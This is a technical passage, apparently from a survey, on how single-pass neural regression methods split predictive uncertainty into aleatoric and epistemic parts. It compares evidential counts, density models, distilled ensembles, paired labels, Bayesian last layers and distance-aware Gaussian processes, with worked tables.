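The gradient goes to zero as ν does, so a training example with a very small virtual count stops correcting the prediction. Wu and colleagues call this evidence contraction. However, their limit holds β fixed, which makes the width s of the Student-t grow without bound. If ν falls along the equal-likelihood curve, β falls with it and the gradient does not change. The gradient therefore vanishes because the width is too large, much as a mean-and-variance network gives little weight to regions where its predicted variance is high.

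Wu and colleagues add a penalty equal to the absolute error divided by the total variance, and they stop its gradient from reaching ν, α and β. The penalty therefore trains only γ and adds no information about the split. Its gradient is also proportional to ν/(1 + ν), so it vanishes as ν approaches 0, as does the gradient it is meant to replace. Wu and colleagues mention that Oh and Shin treat the loss of accuracy as a multi-task learning problem.

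### Counts from the density of the training data

A more direct way to determine ν is to estimate how many training examples resemble the input. Charpentier, Borchert and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Posterior Network*, do this with a density model. An encoder first turns the input into a short list of features, z. A linear layer reads off a mean and a mean square for the outcome, and a normalizing flow estimates the density of z among the training examples. (A normalizing flow is a model that reshapes a simple distribution by reversible steps, so that its density is easy to compute and always integrates to one.) The virtual count for the input is

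n = N_H · p(z),

where the constant N_H is a budget of certainty. Because the density integrates to one, raising the count on the training data lowers it somewhere else. In deep evidential regression, nothing forces this exchange.

The network then performs a conjugate update with n virtual readings. For regression, the outcomes are first rescaled, and the prior has a count of 1, a mean of 0 and a mean square of 100. The posterior count is n + 1, and the posterior mean and mean square are weighted averages of the prior's and the network's values. In NIG terms, these averages are γ and γ² + β/α, and the tie is ν = 2α = n + 1. The tie is harmless here because the count is set by the density rather than by the tails of the labels.

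Suppose the linear layer outputs a mean of 2 and a mean square of 4.67, which implies a noise variance of 0.67. The split then depends on the density as follows.

| Density count n | γ | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1.99 | 1.02 | 0.003 |
| 30 | 1.94 | 4.27 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 1.50 | 52.5 | 13.1 |

The epistemic part grows as the density falls, as it should. The update also mixes in a prior with a very large variance, which makes the aleatoric part grow too. The aleatoric part therefore no longer describes only the noise the linear layer has learned. If n falls to 1 or below, α is at most 1 and neither part is finite, so the count itself is the better measure for very unfamiliar inputs.

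This mixing may explain a result from Charpentier and colleagues' depth experiment, in which they trained on indoor scenes and tried to detect outdoor driving scenes. The detection score was 98.9 out of 100 with the aleatoric measure and 93.2 with the epistemic one, so a user who expected only the epistemic measure to respond to unfamiliar scenes would have misinterpreted both measures.

For given features and a given budget, the density determines a unique split, but the units of the count n are a convention. Doubling the budget doubles every n, and stretching every feature by a factor of two divides the density by 2 per feature, or by 64 for six features. Charpentier and colleagues found that scaling the budget with the number of features helped, but they do not derive it from the number of training examples. Ten times as much data of the same kind would therefore leave the density roughly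 unchanged, and the epistemic part would also stay roughly the same unless the user raised the budget.

The ensemble version has the same problem because it adds its members' counts as if each network had been trained on different readings. Five networks trained on the same data would have about five times the count of one, which is the same error as entering each reading five times in a conjugate update.

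The count also depends on what the encoder has learned to represent. Charpentier and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies shapes. If its features do not encode colour, it will probably not detect a change of colour, however extreme. Similarly, a depth network trained on very few pedestrians could give a pedestrian nearly the same features as a post. The density at those features would be high because posts are common, so the network would report low epistemic uncertainty for the pedestrian. Fitting the density to the raw pixels would avoid this dependence on the task, but earlier work had found densities of raw images unsuitable for recognising unfamiliar images.

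Charpentier and colleagues prove that the count goes to zero far from the data. If we multiply almost any input by a growing factor, the density of its features tends to zero. The proof assumes an encoder built from rectified linear units, a density with bounded derivatives, and a condition that stops the features from becoming constant or redundant. The theorem covers only inputs that move off to infinity, not a pedestrian in an ordinary street or a gap between two clusters of training data.

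The training loss is an outer loss with an entropy reward. If the count were unrestricted, the minimum of this loss would depend on the strength of the reward, as it does for the methods with fixed targets. The density model restricts the count, but the encoder trains together with the linear layer and the flow, and can still move or rescale the features to lower the loss. Charpentier and colleagues choose the strength of the reward by grid search. They also fit the flow separately before and after joint training, which brings it closer to the actual density of the features.

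*PRESCRIBE* (Cheng, Chi and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to predict how altering one gene changes the activity of many genes in a cell. The prior is the profile of untreated cells, so the prediction for an unfamiliar gene falls back towards "no change". The count shows whether a prediction of little change is supported by related genes in the training data (a high count) or comes from the prior (a low count).

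However, Cheng and colleagues rescale the count so that it varies by no more than a factor of two, so only the order of the counts is informative, not their absolute size. They also combine the count with the prediction's entropy into one confidence score, which they train to rank genes by the measured distance between predicted and actual cell populations. This helps filter out bad predictions, but it makes the score depend on known errors as well as density, so the score no longer measures familiarity alone.

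### Unfamiliar examples and distilled ensembles

We can show the network examples of unfamiliar inputs instead of using a density model to identify them. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) sets a large target count for the ordinary training data and a target count of zero for a second set of inputs from outside the domain, so that the prediction there returns to the prior. These targets make the split unique on both sets because the loss penalises a wrong count directly.

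The target counts that the user chooses largely determine the split. With a target count of 100 for all ordinary data, the epistemic share is about 1% at every ordinary input, whether it is a road surface that appears in thousands of photographs or a pedestrian who appears in three. The method can mark the boundary of a domain, but its targets contain no information about how epistemic uncertainty varies within it. The model also has to extrapolate the count to inputs that resemble neither the ordinary nor the anomalous training data. Charpentier and colleagues object that real anomalies are diverse, rare or unknown in advance, so a representative set is often impossible to collect.

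Their own comparison, which used classifiers, illustrates the problem. They trained a prior network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of objects, with photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar examples. Its epistemic uncertainty scored 99.9 out of 100 for identifying house numbers as unfamiliar. For photographs of faces, which were not in its training data, it scored 59.6, against 76.9 for the density-based network. For images with wrongly scaled pixel values, the prior network scored 38.3 and the density-based network 94.9.

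The same framework can take its targets from an ensemble, in a procedure called ensemble distribution distillation. Each member outputs a mean μ and a noise variance σ² for an input, and a single "student" network learns an NIG-like distribution under which these pairs are likely. In the NIG density, the terms that contain ν are

½ log ν − ν(μ − γ)²/(2σ²),

so the best ν is 1 divided by the average of (μ − γ)²/σ² over the members. For the pedestrian, the five means had a variance of 3.4 around 12 metres. If every member also outputs a noise variance of 0.6, the best ν is 0.6/3.4 = 0.18, and the epistemic share is 1/1.18, or 85%. This is the split of 3.4 and 0.6 that the ensemble itself gives.

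Ordinary distillation would fit one Gaussian to the ensemble's combined prediction. It would reproduce the total variance of 4 but lose the disagreement among the members, as *Regression Prior Networks* points out. The distributional version keeps the disagreement but requires training the ensemble first. The student's epistemic part then has the same interpretation as the ensemble's disagreement.

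The student can also lose this information on inputs where it wasn't trained on the ensemble's outputs. In the CIFAR-10 comparison by Charpentier and colleagues, an ensemble had an epistemic score of 89.2 for images with wrongly scaled pixels, while a distilled network had a score of 15.8.

### Two labels for the same input

The remedies so far import a count from somewhere other than the outcomes. A second label at the same input can reveal the split from the outcomes themselves. Suppose that two labels share one unknown mean and have separate noise:

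y₁ = μ + e₁, y₂ = μ + e₂.

The noise terms are independent of each other and average to zero whatever μ is. All the products that involve noise therefore vanish from the covariance, which leaves

Cov(y₁, y₂) = Var[μ].

The difference y₁ − y₂ cancels the mean, so half of its average square is E[σ²], the aleatoric part. Both parts can now be calculated from observable quantities. For an NIG, the correlation between the two labels is the epistemic variance divided by the total variance, which equals 1/(1 + ν). Points on the equal-likelihood curve that predict any single label equally well therefore give different predictions for pairs of labels. For the ν = 9 and ν = 1 cases in the earlier table, the correlation would be 0.1 and 0.5, respectively.

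In an ordinary dataset, however, the true mean μ at a given input is fixed, even if nobody knows it, rather than redrawn each time. Independent labels at that input therefore have zero covariance. A million pairs of them would confirm the zero covariance and also let us estimate μ almost exactly.

The covariance is non-zero only when we pool pairs from inputs with different means. The error-free instrument from earlier measured objects of length 1 and length 3. Two readings of the same object are either (1, 1) or (3, 3), so over all the pairs the covariance is 1 and the average squared difference is zero. A model that does not receive the object as input should therefore attribute all of its variance of 1 to differences between objects. If a model does receive the object and has learned to use it, its predicted mean already accounts for the difference, and the remaining covariance is zero.

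The covariance within pairs therefore measures how much the true mean varies among inputs that the model treats alike. This variation is a form of ignorance, because a better model could tell those inputs apart. With unlimited data, a flexible model would eventually distinguish all inputs with different means, and the covariance would vanish, as epistemic uncertainty should.

*Experts Don't Cheat* (2024) turns this into a training method for models that predict an expert's answer. During training, the model predicts one expert's answer, then predicts a second expert's answer given the first. The experts answer independently, so seeing the first answer doesn't help a model that already has the right distribution of answers. The paper calls using the first answer "cheating", and the amount of cheating indicates the model's epistemic uncertainty.

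The conjugate update shows what this would look like in regression. Once the first label is known, the predicted mean for the second moves from γ to

γ + (y₁ − γ)/(1 + ν).

The epistemic share is the fraction of the gap between the original prediction and the first label that the prediction for the second label should cover. Suppose the network predicts 12 metres for both the window and the pedestrian, and the first label in each case turns out to be 14. The prediction for the second label should then move to 12.1 metres for the window, where the epistemic share is 5%, and to 13.7 metres for the pedestrian, where it is 85%.

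The guarantees of *Experts Don't Cheat* depend on calibration. A model is second-order calibrated if, among all inputs it treats alike, the true outcome distributions vary as much as it predicts. The paper proves that second-order calibration is equivalent to ordinary calibration on pairs of answers, which we can check with data. A model calibrated on pairs yields confidence intervals for the true probability of each answer and a test for answers that no expert would give. For yes-or-no questions, a separate set of paired answers gives useful intervals even if the model is badly calibrated, without assumptions about the form of the true probabilities.

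These results solve the identification problem with data that single-label training lacks, but such data are hard to get. The two labels must be independent given the input. Labels from two doctors who read the same scan separately may meet this condition. If the input is a photograph of a shop window, two laser measurements of the distance to the window do not, because both depend on the actual distance, which the photograph does not fully determine. Their covariance would therefore count as epistemic some uncertainty that no network could remove with the photograph alone.

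Small shares also take many pairs to detect. If the labels are roughly Gaussian, distinguishing a correlation of 0.05 from zero by two standard errors takes about 1,600 pairs. The estimate is only an average for a group of inputs, and one pedestrian in the group may be much less familiar than the rest. The calibration applies only to inputs like those in the paired data, so it does not protect against distribution shift.

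### Teaching the network its counts

If we can count how often something like the input occurred in training, we can use that number as a label for the virtual count. Wang (2026), in *Decoupling Is Not Identification*, tested this in a small language model trained on about a million characters of *Moby-Dick*. The model predicts the next character from the previous eight, which is classification rather than regression, and its second-order distribution is a Dirichlet. Exact repeats are common in text, so Wang could look up how often each string of eight characters occurred.

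In the usual evidential classifier, the Dirichlet's counts determine both the prediction and its strength, and each count is at least 1. With 48 possible characters, a prediction of 99% then requires a total count of at least 4,700, even if the string appeared only once in training. Wang gave the total count a separate output, so it could change without affecting the predicted probabilities. For 80% of the strings, an extra loss compared the logarithm of this output with that of the true count plus a small constant. The other 20% were included in ordinary training but had no count labels.

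Separating the outputs was not enough. Wang measured the rank correlation between estimated and true counts for strings without count labels, controlling for the model's confidence. He included only strings that occurred at least twice and were nearly always followed by the same character.

| Measure on strings without count labels | Standard evidential training | With count supervision |
|---|---|---|
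| Rank correlation with the true count | 0.001 | 0.201 |
| Correct order in matched pairs | 53% | 82% |

Each matched pair contains two strings with the same predicted character and nearly the same confidence, but one occurred at most twice in training and the other at least 20 times. After standard training, accuracy on these pairs was close to the 50% expected by chance, so the network had learned almost nothing about frequency. Supervision clearly helped, and the improvement carried over to new strings. It also made the count useful for distinguishing strings that never occurred in training from those that did, which the entropy of an ordinary model's predictions could not do.

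The correlation of 0.201 is still modest, and the supervised model's numbers were not good estimates of the counts. Across all held-out strings, a constant guess had a smaller error on the logarithmic scale than the model, 0.304 against 0.575. Most strings are rare, so a constant near the typical count is hard to beat. For strings that occurred at least 20 times, the model did better, with an error of 0.963 against 1.611 for the constant.

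A correct count might also not predict mistakes. Wang sorted the test predictions from least to most uncertain and averaged the error rate over all cut-offs, so a lower score is better. Sorting by entropy gave 0.283 and sorting by low count gave 0.515. The model was wrong on about 52% of the test characters, so sorting by count was hardly better than a random order. When Wang tuned a mixture of the two scores on a validation set, the best mixture gave the count no weight.

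A count of past cases can correctly identify lack of exposure without being useful for deciding when to refuse, because the chance of error also depends on noise. Frequent strings can be ambiguous, and rare ones can be easy to continue. More than half of the model's errors followed strings that appeared in its training data.

For regression, a count label also needs a definition of a repeat. Two photographs are never identical, so the definition has to set a distance measure and a radius within which training examples are treated as repeats. The supervised count would then be unique and meaningful, but only as the number of neighbours under that measure and radius. Wang recommends choosing the target with a particular decision in mind and testing it on that decision.

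### Consistency between misses above and below the prediction

The last remedy looks for errors in the predicted mean instead of estimating a count. Zhao and Chen (2025), in *Post-Hoc Split-Point Self-Consistency Verification*, attach a small network to a regression model that is already trained. For each input it estimates the average absolute miss, M, and the average miss among labels above the prediction, a, and below it, b. If the prediction equals the true mean, these satisfy

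M = 2ab/(a + b).

To prove this, let p be the probability that a label falls above the prediction, and ignore exact hits. Deviations from the true mean average to zero, so pa = (1 − p)b, which gives p = b/(a + b). Substituting this into M = pa + (1 − p)b gives the formula. The proof requires no assumption about the shape of the noise.

Zhao and Chen treat any departure from this identity as epistemic uncertainty. To avoid a division, they multiply it by a + b and use |2ab − M(a + b)| as their score. Their proof shows that this score equals

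|μ − γ| · |a − b|,

where μ is the true mean and γ the prediction. It is therefore zero if the prediction is right, but also if a = b. Suppose that an outcome is 0 with probability ¾ and 4 with probability ¼, so that its mean is 1. A prediction of 2 is wrong by 1, yet every label misses it by exactly 2, so a = b = M = 2 and the score is zero. Zhao and Chen acknowledge these balance points and list them as a limitation. In the classification version, a class with a predicted probability of one half always has a score of zero in the ideal case, whatever its true frequency.

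They argue that noise does not affect the discrepancy because it rescales M, a and b together. Rescaling keeps a zero discrepancy at zero, but it changes the size of a nonzero one. Doubling all three numbers doubles the departure from the identity and quadruples the score. A better argument is available when the noise is Gaussian. If the error in the mean is small compared with the noise, a − b is about 0.73 times that error, so the score is about 0.73(μ − γ)² at any noise level. With skewed noise, a and b differ even when the prediction is right, and the same small error in the mean then produces a larger score where the noise is larger.

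Epistemic variance, Var[μ], averages the squared error over all the means that remain plausible, whereas the score is meant to estimate the squared error of one network's prediction. If we could estimate that network's error well, including its sign, we could correct the prediction. A model can also be right by luck at an input where epistemic variance is high, and the score should then be zero.

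The information comes from labels at neighbouring inputs, under the assumption that the distribution of the errors changes smoothly. A network that is too simple for the data errs systematically in one direction, which the score can detect. A network that overfits has small errors on its training labels, so the score has little to detect. Outside the training data there are no errors to learn from, so the three estimates have to extrapolate, and the theorem doesn't require them to become inconsistent there. The score rose sharply outside the training range on the cubic curve, but it had the highest correlation with the errors on only two of nine small datasets.

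### The remedies compared

| Remedy | What it adds | Unique split? | What the epistemic part reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised penalty | A different scale for the misses | Only at the extreme, ν = 0 | The course of training |
| Tied counts | A fixed ratio of ν to α | Yes | Heavy tails in the labels |
| Density-based counts | A density model and a budget | Yes, for given features and budget | How common the features were in training |
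| Unfamiliar examples | Chosen inputs with target counts | Yes, on the inputs with targets | Resemblance to the chosen examples |
| Distilled ensemble | Several means and variances per input | Yes, where the ensemble supplies them | Disagreement among the networks |
| Repeated labels | A second independent label | Yes, on average over a group | Differences between inputs that the model treats alike |
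| Supervised counts | Frequencies in the training data | Yes, where there are count labels | Past exposure, under a chosen definition |
| Split-point analysis | Misses above and below the prediction | No, it gives a score and not a variance | Error in the predicted mean |

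## Bayesian regression on a network's last layer

When we fit a straight line to 100 labels, every label helps to determine the line's slope and its height at zero, and so carries information about the prediction at every input. Bayesian linear regression uses this to calculate the virtual count ν from the training inputs. The same calculation works on the features in a neural network's last hidden layer, which gives a single-pass model that calculates ν from those features instead of training the network to output it.

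### The conjugate update with shared weights

Let φ(x) be a list of d features of the input x, and suppose that

y = wᵀφ(x) + noise,

where wᵀφ(x) is a weighted sum of the features and the noise is Gaussian with variance σ². The weights w and the variance σ² are unknown, but they are the same for all inputs. The NIG prior carries over, with a matrix Λ₀ in place of the count behind the mean:

σ² ~ inverse-gamma(α₀, β₀)

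w given σ² ~ Gaussian(w̄₀, σ²Λ₀⁻¹)

Λ₀ is a precision matrix, and larger values on its diagonal hold the weights closer to their prior centre w̄₀. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood of n labels and completing the square, as before, gives a posterior of the same form:

Λ = Λ₀ + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ

w̄ = Λ⁻¹(Λ₀w̄₀ + Σ φ(xᵢ)yᵢ)

α = α₀ + n/2

β = β₀ + ½(Σ yᵢ² + w̄₀ᵀΛ₀w̄₀ − w̄ᵀΛw̄)

If the only feature is the constant 1, Λ is the count ν and these formulas reduce to the ones for repeated readings. *Deep Bayesian Bandits Showdown* (Riquelme, Tucker and Snoek, 2018) gives the same update, except that its formula for β contains the inverse of Λ₀ where it should contain Λ₀. The error doesn't change the result there because the prior centre is zero.

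For a fixed σ², the mean at an input is wᵀφ, which has variance σ²φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. In the NIG that variance is σ²/ν, so

1/ν(x) = φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x)

total variance: E[σ²] · (1 + φ(x)ᵀΛ⁻¹φ(x)), with E[σ²] = β/(α − 1).

Λ contains no labels, so we can compute ν for every input from the features and the prior before measuring any outcomes. The labels determine the noise variance through β.

The equal-likelihood curve is no longer an obstacle. All the labels depend on the same draw of w, so we can't change ν at one input without changing the rest of the model.

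### A line through 100 points

Take the features (1, x), a prior precision of 1 for each weight, and 100 training inputs spread evenly over the range from −1 to 1. The inputs add up to 0 and their squares to 33.3, so Λ has 101 and 34.3 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The factor is therefore

φᵀΛ⁻¹φ = 1/101 + x²/34.3.

| x | φᵀΛ⁻¹φ | ν with 100 points | Epistemic share | ν with 10,000 points |
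|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01 | 101 | 1% | 10,001 |
| 1 | 0.04 | 25.6 | 4% | 2,501 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 7.9 | 11% | 769 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 1.4 | 42% | 132 |
| 10 | 2.92 | 0.34 | 75% | 33 |

At x = 0 the prediction depends only on the line's intercept, so the count is 101, made up of the 100 labels plus one for the prior. Further out, any error in the slope is multiplied by x, so the prediction at x = 5 is about as uncertain as an average of 1.4 direct readings at that point.

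A hundred times as much data raises every count about a hundredfold, which neither deep evidential regression nor the density-based counts guarantee. The units of ν are also less arbitrary than those of a density, because rescaling a feature leaves φᵀΛ⁻¹φ unchanged apart from the effect of the prior. The average of 1/ν over the training inputs can't exceed d/n, which is 0.02 in this example, and the actual average is 0.0196.

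### The assumptions behind the split

The split depends on three assumptions besides the prior: the features are fixed in advance, the true mean is a weighted sum of them for some w, and the noise is independent from label to label with the same variance everywhere. Under these assumptions, the scatter around the fitted line identifies σ², because two weights can't fit the noise in 100 labels. If there were as many features as labels, the weights could usually fit every label exactly, so little scatter would remain and the split would depend heavily on the prior.

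The first assumption fails when the network's features were trained on the same labels. Overfitting then makes E[σ²] too small, which shrinks both parts of the variance because each contains it. Estimating the noise from labels held out of training removes most of this bias, as it does for Nix and Weigend's network.

### A curve fitted by a line

The second assumption can fail badly. Suppose the outcome is exactly x², with no noise, and we fit a line to the same training inputs. The best line is flat, at a height of about a third. The table shows its prediction at x = 5 under a weak prior on the noise. The true value there is 25.

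| Training points | Prediction | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Total standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.33 | 0.090 | 0.066 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 0.089 | 0.0007 | 0.30 |

The prediction misses by more than 60 of its own standard deviations with 100 points, and by more than 80 with 10,000. The model treats the curvature as noise, so its estimate of the aleatoric variance is 0.09 when the true value is zero. The epistemic variance shrinks because the data determine the best line very precisely. But even the best line is wrong, and Var[μ] doesn't include that error because it covers only the lines the model allows.

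This is the usual situation when a fast model approximates a slow simulation, because simulations have almost no noise. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, also conclude that for such models, Bayesian uncertainty about the parameters vanishes with more data while the error from the wrong model form remains. They fix the noise at its true, tiny value instead of estimating it, so the misfit can't show up as aleatoric variance either.

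To remedy this, they widen the distribution over the weights. For each training point, they find the weights that best fit the data while predicting that point exactly. In the example, this would give 100 different lines, each passing through one point of the curve. The spread among these lines does not vanish as the data grow. For linear models, the method takes about twice as long to train as the ordinary Bayesian calculation. Lines fitted between −1 and 1 would still not reach 25 at x = 5, so the method helps mainly within the range of the data.

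### Noise that depends on the input

Suppose the mean really is a line, but the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 for negative x and 1 for positive x. A model with constant noise estimates a variance of about 0.5 everywhere. Its aleatoric error bars are about seven times too wide on the left and about 30% too narrow on the right. The epistemic part is wrong too, because Λ gives a noisy label as much weight as a precise one.

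If we knew the relative noise at each input, we could weight the labels accordingly and keep the conjugate update. Usually we have to learn it. In *CLAPS*, Kim, Choi and colleagues (2025) first train a mean-and-variance network, whose variance output they call h²(x). They then freeze the network and compute

Λ = λI + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/h²(xᵢ),

where I is the identity matrix and λ the prior precision. The aleatoric part is h²(x) and the epistemic part is φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. Because the noise is already inside Λ, the virtual count is now h²(x) divided by φᵀΛ⁻¹φ.

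Errors in the learned variance therefore affect both parts. A region that the network fits badly looks noisy, so its labels count for less. Overfitting is more dangerous, because a memorised label with h² = 0.01 counts as much as a hundred labels with h² = 1, which makes the model overconfident about both the noise and the mean nearby. The method also treats h² as known, whereas the conjugate model represents uncertainty about σ² through α.

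A flexible variance function is also harder to estimate than a constant variance, because only nearby labels help to estimate the noise at a given input, while all n labels help to estimate a constant. A few large residuals in one region could come from noise or from a bend in the true curve. The data can separate these explanations only if we assume that the mean, the noise level or both change smoothly.

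### Taking the features from a network

The simplest neural version, which Riquelme and colleagues call Neural Linear, starts from an ordinary trained network. They discard its output weights, use the remaining layers to compute φ(x) for each training input, and apply the NIG update to those features. They used this method to choose among actions with uncertain rewards, where new labels keep arriving. They update the regression after each label but retrain the network only occasionally, and must then recompute all the features.

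A prediction takes one run of the network to obtain φ(x), then about d multiplications for the mean and d² for φᵀΛ⁻¹φ. *Efficient Analytic Uncertainty Quantification for Multi-Modal Regression* (2026) uses 64 features, so computing φᵀΛ⁻¹φ takes about 4,100 multiplications, which is negligible compared with the computation in the rest of the network.

Last-layer Laplace also works on an already trained network, but it keeps the output weights. It holds all earlier weights fixed and approximates the posterior over the output weights by a Gaussian centred on their trained values, with a covariance equal to the inverse of the loss's curvature there. *Uncertainty in the era of machine learning for atomistic modeling* (2025) traces the Laplace approach for neural networks to MacKay's work in the early 1990s, and *Laplace Redux* (2021) provides a software library for it. For regression with Gaussian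 noise of known variance, the loss is quadratic in the output weights, so the approximation is exact for the given features. The result is the conjugate model with σ² fixed.

Recent regression work uses last-layer Laplace mainly because it takes little compute. *Bayesian meta-learning for modeling Alzheimer's disease progression* (2026) fits a separate last layer for each patient to keep the network from becoming arbitrarily confident at times far from the patient's observed visits. *How to Train a Shallow Ensemble* (2026), which predicts the energies of atomic systems, uses a scalar to calibrate the covariance. Such a calibration multiplies the epistemic uncertainty by the same factor at all inputs, so the features still determine where it is large or small.

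Variational Bayesian last layers learn the distribution over the weights by gradient descent. Harrison, Willes and Snoek (2024), in *Variational Bayesian Last Layers*, give the last weights a Gaussian distribution with mean w̄ and covariance S, and maximise the average over training examples of

log N(y; w̄ᵀφ, σ²) − φᵀSφ/(2σ²) − KL/n.

Here N is the Gaussian density and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the prior over the weights. The middle term penalises uncertainty about the mean at the training inputs, while the divergence stops S from shrinking to zero. For fixed features and noise, the best S is the inverse of

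S₀⁻¹ + Σ φ(xᵢ)φ(xᵢ)ᵀ/σ²,

where S₀ is the prior covariance. This is the exact Bayesian answer.

The first two terms are the negative of an outer loss. In evidential networks, combining such a loss with a penalty of fixed strength λ gave the posterior for 1/λ labels. Here the penalty has strength 1/n, which gives the posterior for n labels, the number in the training set. All n labels are also evidence about the same unknown weights.

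Harrison and colleagues can train the features together with the last layer or freeze them first. Joint training risks making the posterior too narrow, because flexible features can adapt to the labels. They expected this problem with weak priors on the features but did not see it in practice, and they credit the randomness of training on small batches. Either way, a regression prediction has the closed form

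y ~ Gaussian(w̄ᵀφ, φᵀSφ + σ²),

and needs one run. They also tried a version with uncertain features, but it has to sample the earlier weights and so gives up the single pass.

*Exact Bayesian layers via characteristic functions* (2026) objects that this Gaussian can't represent skew or heavy tails, and that modeling uncertainty only in a linear layer can't properly predict uncertainty where data are sparse. The NIG version would restore the heavy tails that come from an unknown noise level. Changing the prior on the last layer's weights does not address the second objection, which concerns the features.

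### Gaussian processes on network features

With the features (1, x), epistemic uncertainty grows without limit as x moves away from the data. With learned features it might not grow at all, since φ(x) can level off. A Gaussian process is a distribution over functions that controls this behaviour directly through its kernel. The kernel sets how strongly the function's values at two inputs are correlated before any data arrive. Bayesian linear regression is the special case with kernel φ(x)ᵀΛ₀⁻¹φ(x′). Another common kernel is exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between the inputs. Far from all the training data this kernel is close to zero, so the labels have almost no influence, and both the prediction and its variance return close to their prior values.

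Distances between the raw pixels of photographs are a poor measure of similarity, so deep kernel learning measures r between the features that a network computes, and trains the network and the Gaussian process together. The exact calculation inverts a matrix with a row for each of the n training examples, which takes time proportional to the cube of n. Two well-known single-pass methods avoid this calculation in different ways.

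Spectral-normalised Gaussian processes (SNGP) replace the kernel with a linear model. In *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022) pass the hidden features through a fixed layer of cosines with random frequencies and phases. Weighted sums of these cosines approximate functions drawn from the Gaussian process. The output weights are trained as usual, and Λ is then summed in a final pass through the data. For squared loss, the variance before scaling by the noise is again φᵀΛ⁻¹φ, so the virtual count is computed as in the example of a line fitted to 100 points. The original version, *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness* (2020), updated Λ at every training step. In *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, SNGP was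 one of the two methods whose results were closest to the known answers.

In the earlier table, 10,000 points between −1 and 1 raised the count at x = 5 to 132, which is right if the true function is a line. A model with a finite set of random cosines also gains confidence far from the data as points are added, but the exact process it approximates would remain uncertain there. Van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021) show the problem in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, using a curve with a gap in the training inputs. SNGP's interval is wide in the gap with 1,000 training points, but with a million, all outside the gap, it is as narrow there as on the data.

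Their own method, Deterministic Uncertainty Estimation (DUE), replaces the training set with a small number of inducing points, which are artificial examples in feature space with learned positions and values. The kernel does not change, so the variance still returns to its prior value far from the inducing points, however large the dataset. In the gap experiment, DUE's interval was about the same width at both dataset sizes. Prediction takes one run of the network and a small calculation with the inducing points. An image classifier with ten inducing points ran 3% slower than an ordinary network.

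### Feature collapse

All these methods use only an input's features, so they share a weakness with the density-based counts. If a pedestrian has the same features as a post, it gets the post's high virtual count. This mapping of unfamiliar inputs onto familiar features is called feature collapse. It can happen in any network, because preserving a difference between inputs lowers the training loss only if that difference helps predict the labels.

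Deep kernel learning encourages the collapse. Its training objective combines a measure of fit with a complexity penalty, log det(K + σ²I), where K holds the kernel values for all pairs of training inputs. van Amersfoort and colleagues show that the measure of fit is constant at convergence, so training can then improve the objective only by lowering the penalty. The penalty is smallest when the training inputs have nearly the same features. Training therefore compresses the feature space, and unfamiliar inputs end up among the familiar ones.

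To limit this, SNGP and DUE restrict how much each layer can change distances. Many modern networks consist of residual blocks, which add a correction g(x) to their input x. If the corrections for two inputs x and x′ never differ by more than a fraction a of the distance between the inputs, the distance between the outputs x + g(x) and x′ + g(x′) is between 1 − a and 1 + a times the original. When a is below 1, the block can't map two different inputs to the same output.

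Spectral normalisation enforces the limit on g. The spectral norm of a weight matrix is the largest factor by which it can stretch any vector. At each training step, the method estimates this norm and scales the matrix down if the norm exceeds a chosen bound c. This prevents only stretching, and even a layer of zeros would satisfy the bound, so the input x added in each block is needed to prevent collapse.

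The guarantee is weak in deep networks. With ten blocks and a = 0.5, distances could still shrink by a factor of about a thousand. Liu and colleagues also note that most networks reduce the number of dimensions, which makes it impossible to preserve every distance, and that a very strict bound pushes each block towards copying its input and reduces accuracy. They therefore tune c on validation data. Other layers can also undo the limit. Van Amersfoort's group found that some batch-normalisation layers, which rescale features during training, stretched distances by up to 12 times. SNGP leaves these layers unconstrained, whereas DUE normalises them too.

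DUE's tests measured how well image classifiers with a deep kernel recognised photographs of house numbers as unfamiliar, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. One method scored 0.498 without the constraint and 0.959 with it. However, the constrained version also used a different network architecture, so the constraint may not explain all of the improvement. Gillis and Trappenberg report a more general warning from earlier work that epistemic estimates of this kind are sensitive to architecture and training choices.

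Preserving distance also helps only if the distance is meaningful. Measured pixel by pixel, an image of a pedestrian in a grey coat may be closer to an image of a grey post than to one of another pedestrian, and a network that preserved those distances perfectly would place the pedestrian near the post.

### Uncertainty about the features themselves

Even without collapse, a last-layer method leaves out uncertainty about which features to use. *Can Bayesian Neural Networks Make Confident Predictions?* (2025) makes this explicit for a network whose inner weights can take a limited number of values. Each set of inner weights gives a Bayesian linear regression. When the inner weights are unknown, the prediction is a mixture of these regressions, weighted by how well each explains the labels. The mixture's epistemic variance includes a term for the differences between the regressions' means,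 which a model with one fixed set of features lacks.

Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. In *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?*, Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) compared last-layer models with models that treat all the weights as uncertain but replace the network with its linear approximation around the trained weights. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the two gave uncertainty estimates of similar quality, and the last-layer models needed far less computation and memory. In a theoretical analysis of networks with random weights, they found that treating all the weights as uncertain had an advantage only when the training examples greatly outnumbered the units in a layer. In their experiments, that advantage disappeared after training.

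They suggest that epistemic uncertainty comes from how a network uses its features, not from the features themselves. The comparison supports this only in part, because both models start from the same trained network. A linear approximation around one set of weights describes small changes to the features, but not the quite different features that another training run might have found. However, Wilson and colleagues report that the last-layer models often rivalled ensembles, which include such differences.

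*Distributed Lag Neural Additive Models* (2026) applies last-layer Laplace to each network in an ensemble and combines the resulting variance with the variation between the networks. Because it runs several networks, the method is not single-pass.

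## Testing estimated splits against a known answer

In a simulation we choose the noise, so we can check an aleatoric estimate against its true value. To check an epistemic estimate, we first have to decide what it should measure. Researchers use several targets, which can give very different values for the same model, data and input.
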